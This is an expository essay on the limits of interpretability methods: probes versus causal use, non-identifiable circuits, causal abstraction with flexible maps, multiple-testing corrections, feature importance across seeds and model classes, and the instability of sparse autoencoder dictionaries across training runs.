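We can't infer an edit's effect on a single prompt from its average effect. Suppose the model refuses 50 of 100 prompts before an edit and 50 afterwards. The edit may have changed none of the model's decisions or reversed all of them.

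A network can process the same prompt with and without an edit to its activations, whereas a patient can't both take and not take a drug. With random sampling turned off, the edit is the only difference between the two runs. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic when the edit is fully specified. Counterfactuals stated in everyday words are harder to verify. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no answer until someone specifies which change to the activations counts as recognising harm.

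### What the common methods establish

Joshi and colleagues compare the claims that researchers would like to make with the evidence that their methods produce. Three of their cases are:

| Method | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A sparse dictionary reconstructs the activations well | The dictionary items are a unique set of concepts |
| Automatic descriptions | A description predicts when an item is active on new text | The item stands for the concept described |
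| Circuit discovery | Ablating some components changes behaviour on the tested prompts | These components are the key mechanism |

The problem with autoencoders is easiest to see without the sparsity. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$, with $q(r(x))\approx x$. For any invertible function $a$,

$$q\big(a(a^{-1}(r(x)))\big)=q(r(x)),$$

so the encoder $a^{-1}\circ r$ and the decoder $q\circ a$ reconstruct the activations equally well. If one item responded to speech and another to music, there would be an equally accurate solution in which both items respond to mixtures of the two. Sparsity rules out many of these mixtures, but several sparse dictionaries can still score about the same.

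With the right data, an autoencoder can provably recover concepts up to their order and scale. Joshi and colleagues describe one that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

Automatic descriptions, which another language model usually writes, show only what an item's activity is associated with. The description "legal language" might perfectly predict when an item is active, even though deleting the item would not change what the model writes.

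A *circuit* is a small part of a network's computation graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, and each edge carries the output of one component to another. Ablating a circuit intervenes on the network, so it supports a causal claim, but other components may be able to perform the same function.

Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. This figure isn't an error rate, because some of the wording may have been meant in a weaker sense. For example, they treated "encodes" as counterfactual language, but many researchers use it to mean only "can be decoded from".

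### Present or used?

Suppose two networks are identical up to a layer with two activations, $z$ and $u$, but the first network outputs $z$ and the second outputs $u$. Every probe on this layer has the same accuracy for both networks, although only the first uses $z$. Probe accuracy therefore fails the shared-value test for the question "Does this network use $z$?"

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated the problem by comparing trained models whose task required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, with models whose task didn't. Probes for the property performed similarly on both.

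In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from a model's activations and measuring what the model can no longer do. They train a linear probe for the property, delete the directions it relies on, and train another probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the model on the altered activations. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

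They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Before they removed anything, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. All figures below are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
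| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Removing information about parts of speech did much more damage than removing random directions, so the model clearly relied on that information. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical roles, but the evidence is weak because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as destructive.

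Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. They also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, but with only six properties they were unlikely to detect one.

Whether a model uses a property also depends on the task. In the runs above, the input included the word BERT was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about where phrases *end* lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

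Later studies found the same gap elsewhere. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 74% of the time on trials where the model had answered wrongly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read off the nesting depth, a distance measure and the most recent unclosed bracket. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, whereas blocking the attention link to the most recent unclosed bracket destroyed performance. (These are different kinds of intervention, so the comparison isn't entirely like for like.)

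A poor probe score also doesn't prove that a part of the network is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing activations in the middle layers with those from another image changed the predicted count, even though probes recovered little about the count from activations in those layers.

### The error of an explanation

Probes, circuits and alignments answer different questions, which makes them hard to compare. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a common format. Treat the network and the inputs of interest as a causal model $\mathfrak C$ whose variables are the activations. A *query* $q$ is any well-defined question about it, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were set to 3, and $q(\mathfrak C)$ is the true answer. An explanation $e$ is a simpler model that gives its own answer, $S_e(q)$.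 The researcher chooses:

- a distribution $\mu$ over queries
- a class $\mathcal E$ of admissible explanations, such as linear probes or circuits
- a measure $D$ of the distance between two answers

The *risk* of an explanation is its average error:

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak C),S_e(q))\big].$$

The task is *identifiable* if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal E$ has the lowest risk. Explanations count as the same if they differ only in ways declared harmless in advance, such as a rotation of the coordinates.

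A finding can then fail in four ways:

- *Estimation error*: another sample or random seed would have given a different result.
- *Misspecification*: even the best admissible explanation fits badly, perhaps because the researcher allowed only linear probes and the network stores the property non-linearly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between estimand and claim*: the researcher measured one quantity and made a claim about another, for instance by treating decodability as proof that the network computes something.

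More data reduces only estimation error. Even with unlimited data, a probe would still measure whether information can be decoded from the activations rather than whether the model uses it, and explanations that fit the data equally well would continue to do so.

### Two pathways

*Dead Salmons* illustrates non-identifiability with a network small enough to analyse by hand. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

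$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A\lor B.$$

There are four candidate circuits: $\varnothing$, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$. To run a circuit, we set every node outside it to 0.

The usual test of a circuit is whether it reproduces the network's output on ordinary inputs. With $\{A\}$, node $B$ is 0, so $Y=A=X$. With $\{B\}$, $Y=B=X$. Both outputs are correct, as is the output of the full circuit $\{A,B\}$. Only $\varnothing$ fails, because it outputs 0 when $X=1$. Three circuits have zero risk, so the task isn't identifiable.

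A common tie-breaker is to prefer the smallest circuit. This leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, and any choice between them is arbitrary because swapping the names $A$ and $B$ leaves the network the same. Worse, this tie-breaker eliminates $\{A,B\}$, the only candidate that includes both of the network's pathways.

Now we also ask what happens when someone sets a single node. A circuit that contains the node predicts the result by setting it. A circuit that lacks the node predicts no effect, since the node is already ablated. Suppose we set $A$ to 1. The network then outputs 1 whatever the input is. The circuit $\{B\}$ still predicts $Y=X$, which is wrong whenever $X=0$. If 0 and 1 are equally common inputs, that is an error half the time. Here are the error rates for all the queries:

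| Circuit | No intervention | $A:=0$ | $A:=1$ | $B:=0$ | $B:=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varnothing$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\{A\}$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\{B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\{A,B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all five queries are equally likely, the risks are 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The task is now identifiable, and the answer is $\{A,B\}$. In general, when some admissible explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations.

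The example also shows a weakness of removal experiments. If we ablate only $A$ in the full network, $B$ still carries the input to the output, so the output doesn't change. The same happens if we ablate only $B$. Someone who tested one node at a time and looked only for changes in the output would conclude that the network uses neither. So the phrase result in BERT is evidence that the model didn't *need* the linearly decodable information at that point, but there may have been a non-linear copy of that information.

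Here we knew which nodes to set. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

### How many circuits?

With ten copies of the input instead of two, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible circuits would pass the usual test, and ten would tie for smallest. Exhaustive searches of small trained networks have also found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour. Even for a single circuit, several interpretations of what its parts compute can fit equally well.

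Large networks rule out exhaustive search, but researchers can look for alternatives deliberately. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 with a standard test, *indirect object identification*. The model has to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" with the name that appeared once. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, with all other edges set to zero. (Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is small but above chance.)

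The penalty wasn't essential. Across 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points, the circuits averaged 987 edges, and just 20 appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that no unique mechanism underlies the task, but some of their results suggest a common core. With the penalty, 20 searches shared 11 edges, which alone solved more than 90% of cases. Three of those edges solved 87%. When the researchers banned these three, searches on the full task failed, although they succeeded on each of its two sentence patterns separately. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. As with nodes $A$ and $B$, removing edges one at a time did not show that the group was important.

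The number of surviving circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they must reproduce. Ranking two names correctly is a lenient test. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues optimised some circuits for the task alone and others to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% with the first goal and 34% with the second.

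Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words in some prompts and rare words in others. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one kind of word also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These results suggest that the models copy common and rare words by the same mechanism. The tests could have missed differences of a percentage point or two, but in small models that demonstrably used two separate mechanisms, the same procedure detected both.

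In other cases the circuits don't transfer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits from variants of a single task, and found pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. Counting circuits therefore doesn't tell us how many mechanisms there are, so we have to test each circuit under the conditions that produced the others.

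A circuit's stability and specificity also depend on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were stable across examples, but ablating the circuit for one task damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the original task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples.

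### Matching a network to an algorithm

A researcher can start with an algorithm, instead of searching for a circuit, and ask whether the network implements it. *Causal abstraction* makes this question precise. The researcher chooses an *alignment map*, which translates activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. To test the map, the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces the coordinates for a variable with their values from another input. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's after the same swap. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs match.

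These swaps are much more demanding than the usual circuit test, and they would have separated the candidates in the two-pathway example. But the result depends on which alignment maps we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, *any* algorithm for a task matches *any* network that solves it, under these assumptions:

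1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The first four are plausible for language models, at least approximately. To see why the theorem holds, suppose the algorithm has a variable for whether two parts of the input are equal. The activations still contain the whole input, so a flexible map can compare the parts and store the result in a coordinate. After a swap, the map can translate back to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, even though the map made the comparison.

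The experiments went further than the theorem, showing that even a network that can't do the task can match an algorithm perfectly. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters matched an algorithm for indirect object identification. With a flexible map, they reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

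Flexible maps didn't always succeed in practice. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% with every map tested, probably because the maps weren't flexible enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

A high score from a linear map is therefore informative, provided the network stores the relevant information linearly. *Dead Salmons* recommends restricting $\mathcal E$ when too many explanations fit because they are too flexible, and adding queries to $\mu$ when too many fit because the network has redundant pathways.

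### Does a network implement one true algorithm?

A realist can accept all of this and still hold that there is a fact of the matter. The weights are fixed and the network performs one definite computation, whether or not anyone can work out what it is. The two-pathway example supports this view, since the network did have two pathways and the right interventions revealed them. So does the work of Makou and colleagues, where different-looking circuits were interchangeable, as we'd expect from a noisy search for a single mechanism.

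*Dead Salmons* replies that its argument doesn't require rejecting realism. A realist who wants to recover the true algorithm still faces the identifiability problem, because they need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

This reply is right, but I think realism has a further problem. Nobody disputes the network's full list of weights and operations, but people use "the algorithm" to mean a much shorter description with variables such as "which name appeared twice". Whether a network has such a variable depends on which alignment maps we allow. Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow all of them, the network implements every algorithm for its task. The realist therefore has to say which maps count and why. Linear maps are the usual choice, but there is strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a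 map's simplicity against its accuracy.

Pragmatists avoid the dispute by judging explanations on whether they help with a chosen test task. Joshi and colleagues object that success on the test carries over to other situations only if the test rules out explanations that pass it but fail elsewhere. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. So pragmatists also need identifiability, but only for the features that matter to their goal.

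### The cost of finding a circuit

Even when the queries determine a unique answer, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of every standard language model. Finding a circuit with at most $u$ neurons that reproduces the network's output for one input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Requiring the circuit to work for all inputs makes the problem harder still. It remains hard even if the network is shallow or if we accept a circuit that is only approximately the smallest.

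Finding the neurons that appear in every sufficient circuit and counting the sufficient circuits are also intractable in general. These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests that they don't.

It's easy to find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another. We can also check whether a behaviour survives every possible ablation within a small group of neurons, because a group of 20 has only about a million subsets. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

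Adolfi and colleagues also propose a less ambitious target, the *quasi-minimal* circuit. It reproduces the output for a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output, but its other neurons may be unnecessary. One can find such a circuit by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. This takes at most 1,000 runs for a network of 1,000 neurons.

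The result depends on the order of removal. In the two-pathway network with $X=1$, removing $A$ first leaves the circuit $\{B\}$, and removing $B$ first leaves $\{A\}$. ACDC, a widely used circuit discovery method, also removes connections one at a time. Chen and colleagues ran it repeatedly on GPT-2, changing only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, and 174 connections appeared in every circuit.

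## Describing one fixed model or summarising a method

Chen and colleagues repeated a circuit search on GPT-2 from different random starting points and found different circuits in the same model. Importance scores also differ between runs, but usually because each run trained a new model. A researcher could report an average and a spread in both cases, but the spread would describe the search method in the first case and the models in the second.

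### What stays fixed and what varies

SHAP is a rule that its inventors wrote down before seeing any particular model. The rule $F$ stays the same and the model varies:

$$f\;\longmapsto\;F(f,\mathcal D,x).$$

With a probe direction it's the other way round. The model $f_0$ stays the same, and the researcher searches a family of statistics $F_\theta$ for the one that scores best on some data $D$:

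$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\,S\big(F_\theta(f_0),D\big).$$

Here $\theta$ could be the weights of a probe or the index of an item in an SAE dictionary. The score $S$ could be how accurately the statistic predicts a label.

A researcher may also want to describe a *learner*, which is a training procedure $A$ that turns a data sample $D$ and a random seed $s$ into a model $A(D,s)$. Now the statistic stays the same and we average it over the models that the learner produces:

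$$\mathbb E_{D,s}\big[F(A(D,s))\big].$$

Bordt and colleagues ask whether a statistic relates to an intuitive concept and what questions researchers can use it to answer, regardless of whether they fixed it in advance or found it by searching. Searching doesn't change what the statistic means, but it does make a good score weaker evidence.

### The price of searching

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 directions in a model's activations for a correlation with some label, and none of them is actually related to it. Each direction has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so about 50 will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5\times10^{-23}$.

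With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to pass, and the strongest of 1,000 unrelated directions will typically reach about 0.2.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, it correlates the main directions of variation in the activations with the sentiment of the review. Some of the correlations are significant at the 5% level, although the network has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan, with no correction for the number of regions, found some that seemed to respond to photographs of people.

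The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 directions, each needs a p-value below 0.00005, and the chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%. Weaker real effects also fail this test, because with 300 sentences a direction now needs a correlation of about 0.23 to pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows some false positives but limits their expected share. We sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last position $k$ at which

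$$p_{(k)}\le 0.05\,\frac{k}{1000},$$

and accept the first $k$ directions. Suppose $k$ is 40, so the cutoff is 0.002. If all 1,000 directions were unrelated to the label, we would expect two of them to fall below this cutoff by chance, and two is 5% of 40. (The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence.)

Another option is to search for directions on one set of sentences and confirm them on another. If the researcher picks a single direction and tests it once on fresh sentences, an unrelated direction has only a 5% chance of passing. If the researcher retests all 50 false positives, about two or three will pass again, so the second test needs a correction for 50 candidates. Sentences that have been used to choose between directions also can't serve as a fresh test of the chosen one.

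We can't count the tests for a trained probe, because training searches a continuous range of directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, which is enough for a linear classifier to fit *any* labelling of 300 sentences perfectly, barring coincidences such as two sentences with identical activations. So perfect accuracy on the training sentences is no evidence, and we need to measure accuracy on new ones.

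Neither remedy helps if two concepts occur together in the data. In the earlier example where every refused prompt mentions a weapon, a weapon detector will still succeed on held-out prompts from the same source. A correction also covers only the choices that someone counts. Trying four layers, three datasets and two ways of averaging over tokens makes 24 searches, even if only the best one appears in the paper. Running several attribution methods on one prediction and keeping the result that looks right is also a search, even though each method is a fixed rule.

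### An average that fits none of the models

Imagine a network that predicts how much power a building will use. Its inputs include readings from two thermometers in the same room. We train it with five seeds and measure how much each model's error rises when we shuffle the readings from the first thermometer:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

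Two of the models rely on this thermometer, and the other three rely almost entirely on the second one. The mean does not describe any of them, because even the closest models are 0.15 away from it.

The mean estimates the average importance we should expect if we keep training models this way. A company planning to install hundreds of separately trained models could use it to estimate the total loss from a faulty thermometer. But if the thermometer failed, the operator of the first model would lose 0.50 and the operator of the fourth would lose nothing.

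Training models with more seeds doesn't solve this. If the spread stayed the same, using 500 seeds would reduce the standard error of the mean from about 0.10 to about 0.01. We would know the average very precisely, but it would still be the wrong value for almost every model.

The opposite mistake is to generalise from one run. Someone who trained only the fourth model might conclude that this kind of network ignores the first thermometer.

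### Importance for a model and for a learner

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define both quantities formally. The permutation importance of feature $j$ for a model $f$ is the increase in its expected loss when we replace that feature's value with a random draw $\tilde X_j$:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j(f)=\mathbb E\big[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb E\big[L(Y,f(X))\big].$$

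Here $X_{-j}$ stands for the other features. The *model-level* importance is $\mathrm{PFI}_j(\hat f)$ for one trained model $\hat f$. The *learner-level* importance is the average of $\mathrm{PFI}_j(\hat f)$ over the models the learner would produce from different training samples. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) extends this definition to other explanation methods, including SHAP.

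Molnar and colleagues vary the training data, whereas only the seed varied in the thermometer example. Comparing five seeds on one dataset shows how much the result depends on the randomness of training, but not how much it would change with another sample of buildings.

A scientist usually cares about neither the model nor the learner, but about the process that generated the data. Molnar and colleagues therefore define a target in the world. It is the importance we would get from the best possible predictor, $f^*(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$. The expected squared error of a trained model's importance then splits into two parts:

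$$\mathbb E\big[(\mathrm{PFI}_j(\hat f)-\mathrm{PFI}_j(f^*))^2\big]=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Variance is how much models from the same learner disagree, which we can see by retraining. Bias is the error of their average prediction, and no amount of retraining reveals it. Any calculation from a finite test set also adds some noise.

A confidence interval for a single model accounts only for the noise from the test set. With enough test data it becomes very narrow, even if another model trained the same way would give a completely different answer.

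Molnar and colleagues illustrate this with data on 918 heart patients. They compare one random forest with the average of 15 forests trained on resampled data. Both analyses rank the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain as most important. The single forest ranks cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram next, while the average ranks sex and a measurement taken during exercise next. In both analyses, the intervals for every feature except the top two include zero, so the rest of the ranking is weak evidence.

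The 15 forests share most of their training data, which makes them more alike than forests trained on separate samples. A naive interval is therefore too narrow. To correct it, Molnar and colleagues estimate the variance of the average as

$$\Big(\frac1m+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\Big)\,s^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of refits, $s^2$ is the variance of the importances across them, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the training and test sets. With 15 refits and 63.2% of the data for training, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide.

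They tested this by simulation, with 10,000 repetitions per setting. A 95% interval should contain the learner-level importance 95% of the time. Depending on the setting, the naive intervals contained it between 21% and 68% of the time, and the corrected ones between 59% and 99%. Intervals based on a fresh dataset for every refit contained it 94% or 95% of the time. With resampled data, adding more refits made the intervals miss it more often, because they kept shrinking although the dataset contained no new information. About 15 refits was a reasonable compromise.

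### From importance to the world

Molnar and colleagues prove that importance scores estimate the target in the world when the loss is squared error and the learner is unbiased, meaning its models average out to $f^*$. The replacement values must also be realistic given the other features, which is called conditional sampling. Unbiasedness is hard to test, and many common practices violate it. For example, regularisation deliberately adds a little bias to make models more stable.

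Conditional sampling also changes what importance measures. Conditional importance measures what a feature adds to the others, so a feature can score zero and still be related to the target. If the two thermometers always agree, the only realistic replacement for the first reading is the reading itself, and the same holds for the second. Both therefore have zero conditional importance, although either one may predict power use very well.

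Ordinary shuffling doesn't have this problem, but it pairs a reading of 15 degrees on one thermometer with 30 on the other. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that the results can be highly misleading when features depend on each other, because the model wasn't trained on such combinations. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) shows that a feature can still have zero importance while being associated with the target.

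### The range across good models

The average over a learner's models depends on how often training produces each kind of model. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) instead ask what is the most and the least that an accurate model could rely on a feature.

They measure the *reliance* of a model on a feature by a ratio:

$$\mathrm{MR}(f)=\frac{\text{expected loss after shuffling the feature}}{\text{expected loss before}}.$$

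A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Next they choose a class of models $\mathcal F$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and collect all the models that are nearly as good as the reference:

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E L(f)\le \mathbb E L(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}.$$

This is the *Rashomon set*, named after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. *Model class reliance* is the range from the smallest to the largest value of $\mathrm{MR}(f)$ among the models in the set.

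The thermometers show how wide the range can be. Let the two readings be identical, $X_1=X_2$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$, where the independent noise $\varepsilon$ also has variance 1. Consider the models

$$f_w(x_1,x_2)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2,\qquad 0\le w\le1.$$

These models all make the same predictions on real data, with a mean squared error of 1. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the error to $1+2w^2$. Reliance on the first thermometer therefore ranges from 1 to 3 among these equally accurate models, and we could not learn which $w$ is right from any amount of data from this building.

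The range also depends on the class. If we allow $w=10$, that model makes the same predictions too, and its reliance is 201.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Outsiders can't inspect the model, but scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. The researchers used 500 of 3,373 defendants to choose a flexible class of models for predicting the score, and the rest to measure reliance. The tolerance was about 10% of the loss.

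| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range across good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

So some accurate models of the score don't use race or sex at all, and shuffling these two features doesn't raise the loss of any accurate model by more than 56%. Every accurate model relies on the second group of features.

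To apply the ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that their class contains a good model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does. COMPAS's reliance on a group includes its reliance on any stand-ins for those features that it uses and the dataset lacks. Nobody outside the company can check this assumption. Even the upper limit of 3.61 partly reflects the class, because the restrictions on its models ruled out higher values.

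In simulations, Fisher and colleagues tried to recover the reliance of the true function using only linear models. As they made the true function more curved, intervals from ordinary retraining began to fail first. Model class reliance still worked under moderate curvature, but its intervals were two to four times as wide, and it failed when the curvature was strong.

When the whole range lies above 1, no model in that class can predict this well without using the feature. The feature may still be unrelated to the target. In the earlier example with $X_1=Y-X_2$, every accurate linear model must use the suppressor $X_2$, which is independent of $Y$.

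### Dictionaries that change with the seed

A sparse autoencoder is also trained. If we hold the language model fixed and retrain the autoencoder with a new seed, we can get a different dictionary, and the difference comes entirely from the autoencoder's training.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the dictionaries differ. They trained two autoencoders, each with a dictionary of about 32,000 items, on activations from one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

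The order of the items in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired each item in one dictionary with one in the other. They chose the pairing with the highest average *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles. They did this twice, once for the directions that detect an item and once for the directions that write it back. They counted an item as shared if it was paired with the same item both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

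By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their items. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 items, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared items were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The item paired with it in the other dictionary responded to something else, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. A clear description is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same item.

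*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier found that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier experiments like this used smaller dictionaries and a different way of enforcing sparsity. In their tests, dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

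### Stable items and shared subspaces

Comparing two dictionaries shows only whether an item in one reappears in the other. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 items. For every item in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained an item with a similarity to it of at least 0.7.

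The average was about 0.75, but it also combines different groups. Roughly 52% of items reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these groups stable and unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable items did far more damage than deleting unstable ones, both to the reconstruction of the activations and to the model's predictions. Unstable items are active less often, so the researchers deleted four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Unstable items also tended to respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable items.

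However, the unstable items aren't just noise, because although the individual directions change from run to run, together they fill much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same flat sheet of paper. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of those features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a typical feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this shows the mechanism can produce unstable items, but doesn't show that it explains all the unstable items in real models.

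More training helped only up to a point. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The method of enforcing sparsity made a larger difference:

| Type of autoencoder | Active items per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
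| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

An *L1 penalty* raises the autoencoder's training loss in proportion to the total size of its activations. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work for several values of $k$. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each item. In these tests, the most stable type reconstructed the model's activations least accurately.

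Gerasimov and colleagues also built a stable dictionary without this loss of accuracy. They pooled items from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them as the starting point for a brief training run. This method requires training several autoencoders first.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report consistency across runs. They measure it as the average similarity of matched items, which reaches 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's much lower figures, because a high average can include many poorly matched items. For example, if 70% of items matched with a similarity of 0.98 and the rest with 0.38, the average would also be 0.80. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*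 (2026) reports the average similarity alongside the share of items above 0.7 and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count.

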